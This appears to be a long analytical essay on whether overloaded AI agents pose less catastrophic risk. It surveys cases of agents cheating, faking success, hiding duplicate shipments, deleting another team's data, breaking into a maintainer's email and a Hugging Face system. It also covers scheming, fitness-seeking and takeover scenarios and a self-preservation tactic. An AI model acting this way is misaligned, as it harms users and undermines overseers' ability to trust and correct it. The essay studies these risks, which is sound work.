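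The agents are told that only the bank balance counts, which probably encourages this. Opus 5.5 still kept to other limits. It considered fixing prices with competitors about thirty times and always decided against it, whereas Opus 5 had proposed or joined a price cartel in all six of its games against other agents.

An agent that looks overloaded may also be ignoring tasks by choice. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) reports that Opus 5 ignored customers' emails about refunds because this saved money and tokens. Someone who only counted the unanswered emails might have concluded that the agent was too busy to reply.

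The simulation is less hectic than a real workday because the agent's inbox refreshes overnight and new mail doesn't interrupt its work. Success in the simulation may also not carry over to real businesses. In Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, agents invent and run real businesses. Eight of the online shops on its website had each made at most four sales and lost between $18 and $503.

### How often agents cheat

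The security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026 to measure how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* that each model goes through 25 scenarios in 11 simulated environments, with five repetitions of each variant. An agent cheats if it tampers with the scoring, reaches the goal in a way that defeats its purpose, or crosses a boundary. In one run, an agent that had to free up space in shared storage deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was using, and finished without filing a report.

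OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated in 62.8%. Models from the same developer can also differ widely, since Google's Gemini 4 Neon cheated in only 8.0%. All of them faced the same tasks, so the differences must come from the models, and probably in large part from how developers trained them. These results don't include a comparison of busy and idle agents, so they can't show whether overload makes cheating more common.

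A low rate of misbehavior on a test may not carry over to real use. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) put Claude Fable 5.2 in an environment that tempts agents to take a shortcut. The model took the shortcut in 34% of runs. When the instructions began with a line saying the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behavior, the rate fell to 7%. The same line made almost no difference for the previous version, Fable 5.1 (57% and 53%). This was a quick experiment in one environment, and peralice calls the results very tentative. But a model that recognizes tests without such a hint could behave much better in them than in real use.

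Detection is imperfect as well. UK AISI used an AI monitor to look for cheating in its tests of hacking ability, and treats the results as lower bounds because the monitor may miss cases. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* reports that all five models in the study took forbidden shortcuts and, when asked afterwards, described doing so as wrong less than half the time. NIST, the American standards agency, warns that its figures show what its current tool detected and are not absolute claims about any model.

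### What goes unreported

Stories about deployed agents don't show how common a problem is. If one session in 10,000 ended in disaster, a million sessions would produce a hundred alarming stories, and someone who read all of them still wouldn't know whether the rate was one in 10,000 or one in ten.

Ordinary satisficing is rarely reported. Someone will tell a journalist if the inbox agent deletes the company's mail, but not if it books the fourth carrier and the food arrives, even if it missed a cheaper truck. Public cases therefore leave out most of the behavior that the overload thesis predicts, so the absence of that behavior from the news is not evidence against the thesis. False claims of success are also underreported, because people discover them only when they check.

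Companies have their own reasons to be selective about which results they publicize. Petersson told Lichtenberg that after a year of running a vending machine with AI, "I don't actually think humans can do much better". Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) relays a local news site's report on an AI-run shop owned by the same company, under a headline saying that the shop has no customers and is losing money fast. Both could be true, since Petersson also said that agents do better in simpler businesses. But someone who read only one of these reports would get a very different idea of what agents can do than someone who read only the other. Gray Swan says that it publishes every result, which removes one source of bias.

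### How errors add up over a long task

Suppose an agent gets each step of a task right with probability r, and a single wrong step ruins the task. Its chance of finishing n steps is rⁿ. The length that it finishes half the time is therefore

n = ln(1/2) / ln(r)

The last column of the table applies the same formula to Monday's 140 messages, with one step for each.

| Reliability per step | Steps with a 50% chance of success | Steps with a 99% chance of success | Chance of getting all 140 messages right |
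|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 69 | 1 | 24% |
| 99.9% | 693 | 10 | 87% |
| 99.99% | 6,931 | 100 | 99% |

Each time the error rate falls by a factor of ten, the agent can handle tasks about ten times as long. A workload that is too much for one model may therefore be manageable for a slightly more accurate one. But a company that wants 99% reliability must assign much shorter tasks, because an agent with a 50% chance of finishing 693 steps can finish only ten with that reliability.

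The formula assumes that errors are independent, but real errors often aren't. Suppose an agent makes no mistakes on half of its tasks and gets 2% of steps wrong on the other half, so it gets 99% of steps right on average. It finishes 62% of 69-step tasks, which is better than the formula predicts, and 50% of 693-step tasks, where the formula predicts 0.1%. Retrying the long tasks it fails would almost never work.

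One error can also spoil every step that follows. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that had to ask a colleague named Alex Turner where to find some files. The agent changed the name on its own chat account to "Alex Turner", sent the question to a different colleague, and spent the remaining 81 turns waiting for an answer. Those turns were all lost to the same error, so it makes little sense to treat them as 81 independent failures by an agent that is 99% reliable at each step.

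Wang and colleagues studied 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems. In the median run, the first error came 18% of the way through. In 72% of the runs, the agents' own record contained evidence against the error before the task failed, and in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it. An AI model did the labeling. Because the study covered only failed runs, it can't show how often agents notice a mistake and recover. That rate matters because repairing nine in ten errors in time is as good as making only a tenth as many.

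METR, an organization that tests AI models, measures progress by a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes at a fixed success rate. Wang and colleagues report that the horizon at a 50% success rate has doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. At that pace, it grows tenfold in about 23 months.

*The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,547 papers, accepts the measurements behind this trend but doesn't treat the trend as a law. Researchers still dispute whether it extends from test tasks to messier real work, and whether the tasks are comparable across generations of models. Handling the inbox is messy work, so the trend is better evidence that agents can finish long tasks than that they can cope with 140 interruptions.

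### Ways to reduce the load

Developers can help an overloaded agent without changing the model. Chen and colleagues report that the software around a model often limits the length of tasks an agent can complete more than the model itself does.

The food company could run 14 copies of its agent and give each one ten messages. This would improve accuracy only if a shorter list made each copy more reliable or left it time to check its work. If each copy still got 99% of its messages right, the chance that all 140 would go well would still be 24%. If reliability rose to 99.9%, the chance would be 87%.

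The copies would also have to coordinate, or two of them might book trucks for the same nine orders. Fourteen copies form 91 pairs that might need to communicate, and 28 copies form 378. Xian and colleagues compare this to the diseconomies of scale in large firms, where the costs of communication and management eventually use up the gains from specialization. A lead agent reduces the links to one per copy, but if every copy reports every problem to it, the lead agent becomes overloaded instead.

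Dividing the work by role can avoid some of this. Anthropic gave Claudius a colleague, Clothius, that designed and sold custom clothing, while Claudius concentrated on food and drinks. The split worked fairly well, which Anthropic attributes partly to the clear separation of roles.

Claudius also had a manager, an agent called Seymour Cash, but the arrangement worked badly. Discounts fell by about 80%, but Cash tripled the number of refunds and approved lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused. The two agents sometimes chatted all night about "eternal transcendence". Anthropic points out that they ran on the same underlying model and shared many blind spots. So although adding an agent increases capacity, it may not improve judgment.

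In the Redwood Research post, Greenblatt describes asking separate copies of a model to check finished work. This helped, but persuasive write-ups sometimes fooled the reviewers. Greenblatt also had the software block the agent from stopping until it declared the task complete in a set sentence, but the agent sometimes did so when the task wasn't complete. The final arrangement mostly solved the problem of unfinished work, but made the agents slower and their output more bloated.

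Notes, databases and reminders let an agent recover information that no longer fits in its context window, but they also preserve mistakes. Vendo's notes listed purchases it had never made. In Vending-Bench 2, Grok 4.7 wrote in its notes that its policy was to hide duplicate shipments. A memory system that reminds the inbox agent of the finance manager's rule could also remind it of a plan to get around that rule.

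Software can also restore an agent to an earlier saved state after a mistake, but this doesn't undo the agent's actions in the world. Wang and colleagues warn that a restored agent may repeat a payment it has already made. They judged that restoring the agent's own state would have been enough in 35 of the 95 failed runs. In most of the others, the agent would have followed the same faulty plan or policy again.

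Developers can also train agents on long or interrupted tasks so that they learn to find their place again. Rewarding only the final result works poorly at first. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time finishes a 693-step task about once in a thousand attempts, so nearly every attempt receives no reward and training has little to reinforce. According to Chen and colleagues, researchers usually respond by rewarding progress at each step.

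Training agents to handle overload requires someone to define progress, and an agent may learn to produce whatever looks like progress. Greenblatt attributes apparent-success-seeking to poor grading of work that is hard to check. Chen and colleagues add that training and testing may rely on the same assumptions about what counts as progress, in which case the tests could miss the problem. The training could therefore produce agents that recover well from interruptions or agents that only appear to.

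### A limit that moves

No remedy will let an agent check every possible delivery route. But overload depends on how much work an agent has relative to how much it can process, and processing is getting cheaper. A simulated year of Vending-Bench 2 costs $810 in fees with GPT-6 Astra and $104 with GPT-6 Sol, which reaches 93% of Astra's score.

People respond to better agents by giving them harder jobs. Greenblatt sees the most misbehavior in models working near their limits, and guesses that this will remain true. Greenblatt also gives a 70% chance that, within a year, these particular problems will be much rarer on tasks of similar relative difficulty, but expects similar problems to persist where even experts disagree about what good work looks like. Petersson, who sells such systems, offers rough guesses that AI could run a vending machine business alone already, something like Walmart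 in about two years, and health care in about five.

Overload could therefore remain common on tasks near the limit of what agents can do, even as it disappears from any particular job. An agent overwhelmed by running the entire food company might have plenty of spare capacity if it handled only the inbox.

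## What overload changes in each catastrophic-risk scenario

Overload is spread unevenly, so a few agents may have plenty of time to plan something dangerous even if most are too busy. Whether that matters depends on the kind of catastrophe. A takeover could start with one agent, while a large accident doesn't require any agent to have a wrong goal. The table lists five scenarios.

| Scenario | Optimization it needs | Likely effect of overloading the agents |
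|---|---|---|
| Takeover by a system with a hidden long-term goal | Search effort toward one goal, kept up over a long time | Less likely, except where agents have time to spare |
| Systems that seek high scores or continued deployment | Hard search within a task, and training that rewards it | Mixed, with less search but more reason to cheat |
| Large accidents | None | More likely |
| Gradual loss of human influence | Selection between companies | Slower, until agents improve |
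| Misuse by people who supply the goal | Enough skill to carry out someone else's plan | Little change, since attackers choose the conditions |

### A hidden long-term goal

Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* describes a "classic schemer" as an intelligent adversary that can get what it wants only by controlling the whole world's resources. Its copies all share this goal, and they can behave well until people put them in charge of something important.

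The scheming scenario depends most on steady pursuit of a goal and the drive for power, so overload should weaken it more than the others. A schemer has to keep its goal through many unrelated tasks, keep its lies consistent and devise an original plan. An inbox agent with 140 unread messages would probably do all of this badly, but some agents have far fewer messages.

Suppose companies run a million agents. In quiet conditions, each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of coherently pursuing something harmful. Under heavy load, the chance is 1 in a million. If all the agents worked in quiet conditions, we would expect 100 cases. If only a tenth of them did, we would expect

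100,000 × 1/10,000 + 900,000 × 1/1,000,000 = 10 + 0.9 = 10.9

Overload has prevented about 89 of every 100 cases, and 92% of the remaining cases come from the quiet tenth of agents. Halving the number of quiet agents would prevent about five more of every 100 cases, while making the busy agents even busier could prevent at most 0.9.

How much safer this makes us depends on what the quiet agents can do. If each case had a 1% chance of ending in a takeover, the chance of at least one takeover would fall from 63% to 10%. But if the quiet agents had the best access to computers and money, so that each of their cases had a 5% chance of ending in a takeover, the chance of at least one would be about 40%.

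### Where agents have time to plan

*Giving AIs safe motivations* (Carlsmith, 2025) uses "dangerous inputs" to mean situations in which an AI that turned against people could succeed. Most agents are probably never in such a situation. Overload protects us from a takeover only if the agents in such situations are also busy.

Automated AI research is the most worrying exception. A developer that uses agents to improve its models has good reason to give them long tasks, plenty of computing power and few interruptions. These agents may also have access to the code that trains their successors. They could still be overloaded, for example if they had to follow hundreds of experiments at once, but the developer would try to fix this because it would slow the research.

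Redwood Research's *Why do misalignment risks increase as AIs get more capable?* roughly estimates the risk if a developer makes no special effort against hidden misalignment. For AI systems that triple the speed of AI research, the risk is about as bad as a 0.25% chance of an AI takeover. The equivalent chance rises to about 5% for systems that speed up research tenfold, and to 25% for systems that can do all of it without people. The post calls these numbers very uncertain. More capable systems can do more of their reasoning where nobody can read it, get more freedom from their developers, and are better at gaining power if they try.

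Some programming agents also work without interruption. *AIs will be used in “unhinged” configurations* describes a popular method in which a short script gives an agent the same prompt repeatedly until the task is done. People often leave these scripts running unattended overnight. Each repetition restates the goal, even if compaction has removed it from the record, but restores a limit only if someone wrote that limit into the prompt. The usual advice is to start without guardrails and add warnings when something goes wrong.

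The agent that broke into Hugging Face during a test of its hacking ability was also working on a single task. *Whoever Defines the Reward Defines the Intelligence* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the agent exploited a previously unknown vulnerability and that Hugging Face later reconstructed roughly 17,600 of its actions. Brinsa stresses that the models had not developed a political agenda. Still, an agent that can take thousands of steps toward a test score could presumably take as many toward another goal.

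Overload can also help a scheming AI if it affects the people trying to stop the AI. AI safety researcher Paul Christiano warned in a lecture that an AI system could recruit human allies and turn people with conflicting goals against each other. *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments* (Gibbs, 2026) reports his example of a government that tries to shut AI down. In that example, people in the street might not know whether they were seeing a problem caused by AI or a government abusing its power.

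### Is goal-directedness strong enough?

Grace's 2022 essay raises a more basic doubt, which applies to quiet agents too. Grace imagines a machine made of a huge number of simple rules, such as "if the body is in the hallway, move north". With enough rules, it could reliably tidy a house. But it would never search for a new way to keep the house tidy, and it would have no tendency to become more of a maximizer. Grace guessed that machine learning was producing something closer to such a machine than to a maximizer.

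Customers may prefer such systems, just as employers often prefer staff who predictably follow rules to staff who advance the company's interests in ways nobody foresaw. Many goals are also too short-term to justify a takeover. For example, someone who mainly wants to win their current timed chess game shouldn't spend that time getting rich to invest in better chess.

An agent also wouldn't necessarily become more coherent by correcting itself. In Grace's example, an agent prefers apples to bananas, values bananas and oranges equally, prefers oranges to pears, and prefers pears to apples. It notices that it sometimes ranks oranges above pears and sometimes below, so it decides to value them equally, but its preferences still go in a circle.

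Defenders of the standard argument reply that how strongly goal-directed a system must be depends on the task. A weakly goal-directed system may be enough to drive a car. But a system that could reliably do something humanity has failed to do, such as preventing every disease, would have to find routes that nobody had thought of, and many such routes involve gathering resources or manipulating people. Competition also makes ordinary goals harder. For example, an election is harder to win when the other party has a powerful AI system too.

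Another reply comes from a commenter on *The hot mess theory of AI misalignment*, who agrees that less coherent systems would struggle to take over the world, but adds that they would also struggle to compete with more coherent ones in the marketplace, and perhaps in training. The commenter is planning for AI systems about as incoherent as humans. A commenter on *Notes on the hot mess theory of AI misalignment* points out that humans often sabotage themselves but still control the Earth and the fate of gorillas.

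Grace also described what we should see if these doubts were right. In one version, companies would mostly want systems that transform text or images without trying to bring anything about. That hasn't happened, since companies now sell agents for all kinds of work. In another version, AI systems would make business plans and pursue profits but rarely do anything shocking. This fits the agents that run vending machines fairly well, though not the one that broke into Hugging Face. So the doubts are still somewhat persuasive for ordinary agents, but less reassuring about agents that developers train to solve problems nobody has solved.

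### Systems that want high scores

Redwood Research uses the term "fitness-seekers" for systems that want to do well in training and evaluation, or want people to keep using them. They need to search hard within a task, but they don't need a plan for the world. Many would be satisfied with very little. Copies may not cooperate with each other, because a copy that cares only about its own reward would report another if that earned it reward.

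Overload gives such a system less time to look for clever ways to cheat, but it also makes honest success less likely. Redwood Research notes that current models seem especially prone to misbehave on ambitious or impossible tasks, perhaps because they can't succeed without cheating or lying. A model that hides one problem may then have to hide that it did so.

A system with a narrow goal can still treat people as obstacles. *'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026) reports Christiano's account of a UK AISI test in which a Claude agent posted malicious code on a public website to complete a challenge. When the software's maintainer stood in its way, the agent hid evidence, created a fake user to support its request, and broke into the maintainer's email. *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning* (Baum, 2026) argues that training can favor treating safety rules as obstacles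 too, when breaking them earns more reward than the penalties take away.

Redwood Research describes four ways in which fitness-seekers could contribute to a catastrophe:

- They do work that only looks good. Developers can test whether a model has become more capable by running experiments, but safety research is harder to check. Capabilities could therefore advance quickly while safety research only appears to.
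- One copy acquires an ambitious long-term goal and passes it to others, for example through shared memory files.
- Someone bribes them. If an agent wants only a high score, then a criminal or another AI system can promise it one.
- They become so capable that taking control is the most reliable way to secure their scores, even though people could have satisfied them cheaply.

Overload mainly weakens the last of these, which requires the most planning. It probably makes the first worse, especially if the people checking the work are overloaded too.

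Overload could either help or hinder the spread of a goal. If each affected copy passes the goal to 0.8 other copies on average, the goal reaches an average of 1/(1 − 0.8) = 5 copies in total and dies out. If each passes it to 1.2 others, it can keep spreading until no unaffected copies are left. Overload might bring this number below 1 if compaction deletes the goal from agents' notes, but it could also push the number above 1 because busy agents depend more on notes that other agents have written. Since the goal has to arise only once, a low average rate of bad goals is less reassuring here than in the example with a million independent agents.

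### Accidents without a wrong goal

Overload makes accidents more likely, because an agent that forgets a limit or loses its place can do damage while trying to help. This fits what Hägele and colleagues inferred from their measurements, that future failures may look more like industrial accidents. In their example, an AI intends to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted by French poetry, and the plant melts down. They conclude that researchers should worry relatively more about mistakes in what training rewards and less about restraining a perfect optimizer.

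They also argue from theory that a language model, which moves from one internal state to the next as it writes, is not an optimizer unless developers train it to be one. To make such a system move steadily toward a goal, developers have to impose many constraints, and the number often grows exponentially with the number of dimensions in which its state can vary.

RobertM's post, *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*, answers that the same reasoning would rule out almost any interesting ability. Almost no possible systems produce grammatical English, but language models do because training doesn't pick systems at random. AI companies are also putting considerable effort into building systems that solve hard problems over long periods.

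RobertM's main objection is that we can learn almost nothing about superintelligent models from results on these ones. A commenter on the post adds that a data center full of geniuses would have to be good at pursuing long projects to be useful. This is a strong objection to using the inference as a forecast for far more capable systems, because a system that can finish a year-long project must already keep its random errors under control.

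Other critics question the inference even for current models. *Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* argues that the experiments do not rule out other conclusions. *The hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* accepts the main observation but says the measure combines at least three kinds of failure with different causes and fixes. Developers might therefore eliminate one kind long before the others, and the remaining failures could look quite different from today's.

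Accidents can also happen in many places at once. Bales points out that AI could make fewer mistakes than people and still cause larger accidents if many connected systems depend on it. Suppose 100 hospitals each have a human delivery dispatcher who fails, independently of the others, on one day in 100. On average, one hospital has a failure each day, but all 100 practically never fail together. If they all switch to the same AI model, which fails everywhere at once on one day in 1,000, the average number of failures falls by 90%, but about once every three years no hospital gets its deliveries.

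### Errors that copies share

Random errors partly cancel when many copies of an agent work at the same time, but errors they share add up. Suppose 10,000 copies each order milk for a different shop, and each order is off by about two pallets in a random direction. Some orders are too large and others too small, so the total is typically off by only √10,000 × 2 = 200 pallets. If every copy also orders a tenth of a pallet too much, that adds 10,000 × 0.1 = 1,000 pallets. This is five times the random error in the total, even though the shared bias in each order is only a twentieth of that order's random error.

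This kind of canceling helps the wholesaler more than the shops. A shop that gets two pallets too few still runs out of milk, and an extra delivery to one hospital doesn't help another that got none. So in many accidents, the harm from random errors adds up just as the harm from shared errors does.

Random errors are more reassuring when the danger is a takeover, because a million copies that each went wrong differently would often interfere with one another. But copies that had all learned the same wrong goal could work together.

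If copies share goals, the 1 in 10,000 in the earlier example could be the chance that training has given the model, and therefore every copy, a harmful goal. With every copy in quiet conditions, the expected number of cases would still be 100, but there would be a 1 in 10,000 chance of a million cases and otherwise none. If the model did have the harmful goal, overload that stopped 99% of the 900,000 busy copies would still leave 9,000 of them, plus all 100,000 quiet ones, pursuing it.

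### Losing influence gradually

People could also lose control without any agent trying to take it. Companies that hand more decisions to AI may grow faster, forcing the others to follow or go out of business. Eventually people might still legally own everything but find it hard to get what they want. This scenario requires selection between companies, but the agents only have to be good enough at their jobs.

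Bales's model doesn't depend on a tireless optimizer either. It even assumes that no single actor dominates the world and that people can keep up with the pace of change. Bales argues only that a catastrophe from interacting harms is plausible enough to explore.

Overloaded agents would slow this process, because companies keep people in jobs that AI does badly. That protection lasts only until the agents improve. Overloaded people would speed it up. If a manager can properly check 20 decisions a day and an agent makes 200, the manager can check only one in ten. The company could limit the agent to 20 decisions a day, but a competitor that didn't would get more done.

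Some people are less worried because we already depend on large companies and governments that can outmaneuver any one of us, yet most of us are better off than our ancestors. This argument is reasonable as long as those institutions need people as workers, customers or voters, but it is weaker if AI can replace people in most of these roles.

### Misuse

Overload offers little protection when a person supplies the harmful goal. The agent doesn't have to remember the goal for long, because the attacker can remind it when it loses track. The attacker can also give the agent a single task and a clear inbox.

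Random failures don't offer much protection either if an agent can easily try again. An agent that breaks into a given kind of network only 5% of the time has a 92% chance of getting in at least once in 50 independent attempts. Bales mentions the WannaCry attack, which cost Britain's National Health Service £92 million, as an indication of the damage a successful cyberattack can do.

Skeptics of AI catastrophe have suggested that lazy and deceptive AI might protect us from misuse. If an agent has learned to do whatever looks good, it might convince a terrorist group that it had designed a weapon when it hadn't. This is plausible for a biological weapon, which is difficult to test, but much less so for hacking, where the attacker can see immediately whether the agent got in.

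Overload may even help attackers, as with the forged invoice, because attackers can take their time, while defending agents often can't choose the conditions they work under.

### What experts expect

Some of the most alarming recent estimates come from Christiano, who helped invent the method of training AI on human ratings and recently joined the OpenAI Foundation's board. *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) quotes a November 2026 lecture in which Christiano described a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. A takeover here means that AI systems pursuing their own goals make the important decisions, and people can no more stop them than a private citizen could stop the US military. If development continues as fast as possible, Christiano thinks the chance is "something like a coin flip".

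A few days later, Christiano told Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, that the risk over the next year is closer to 10% than to 1%, and significantly above 10% if developers proceed at full speed. A constant 10% a year would give a 27% risk over three years, while a coin flip over three years works out to about 21% a year. The two estimates are compatible because the coin flip assumes full speed. Christiano was speaking as a private citizen, not for the board.

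The reasons are that Christiano sees about a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if nobody slows down, and thinks no single current method has better than even odds of keeping it under control. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, reports that the hundreds of mathematical results AI produced in about a month helped change Christiano's mind. Weak security adds to the danger because, if a company paused for safety, someone who wouldn't pause might steal its models.

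Overload does little to weaken this argument. Christiano expects the most dangerous systems to come from a period of very rapid AI research, and thinks even a system trained entirely inside a data center could be too capable for people to control. Such a system would face few of the interruptions that make a Monday at the food company difficult.

Other researchers who worry about takeover expect it to take longer. According to a summary of Dwarkesh Podcast's *Ryan Greenblatt* (2026), he puts the chance of some form of AI takeover by 2040 at roughly 35 to 40%. He also thinks AI research is unusually easy to automate because the results are easy to check. If he is right, AI research, one of the quietest settings, could also be one of the first in which agents work without people.

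*Notes on the hot mess theory of AI misalignment* reports that in 2023 Sohl-Dickstein considered harms like industrial accidents or misinformation more likely than a single misaligned system ruling the world. Some skeptics go further and consider it extremely unlikely that AI will destroy humanity. They argue that training favors whatever gets a good score with the least effort, and that conquering the world takes enormous effort. An agent that wanted to protect itself could do so with far less effort, for example by making itself too useful to switch off.

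The argument about effort is convincing for agents that find world conquest difficult, but it weakens as agents get more capable, because the effort and the risk of failure both shrink. Christiano expects this to happen within a few years, while the skeptics expect training to keep producing systems that are better at looking impressive than at doing hard things. The mathematical results are evidence against the skeptics, at least in fields where a computer can check the answer. Where answers are hard to check, as in much of safety research, agents may continue to cut corners, which Redwood Research regards as a danger in itself.
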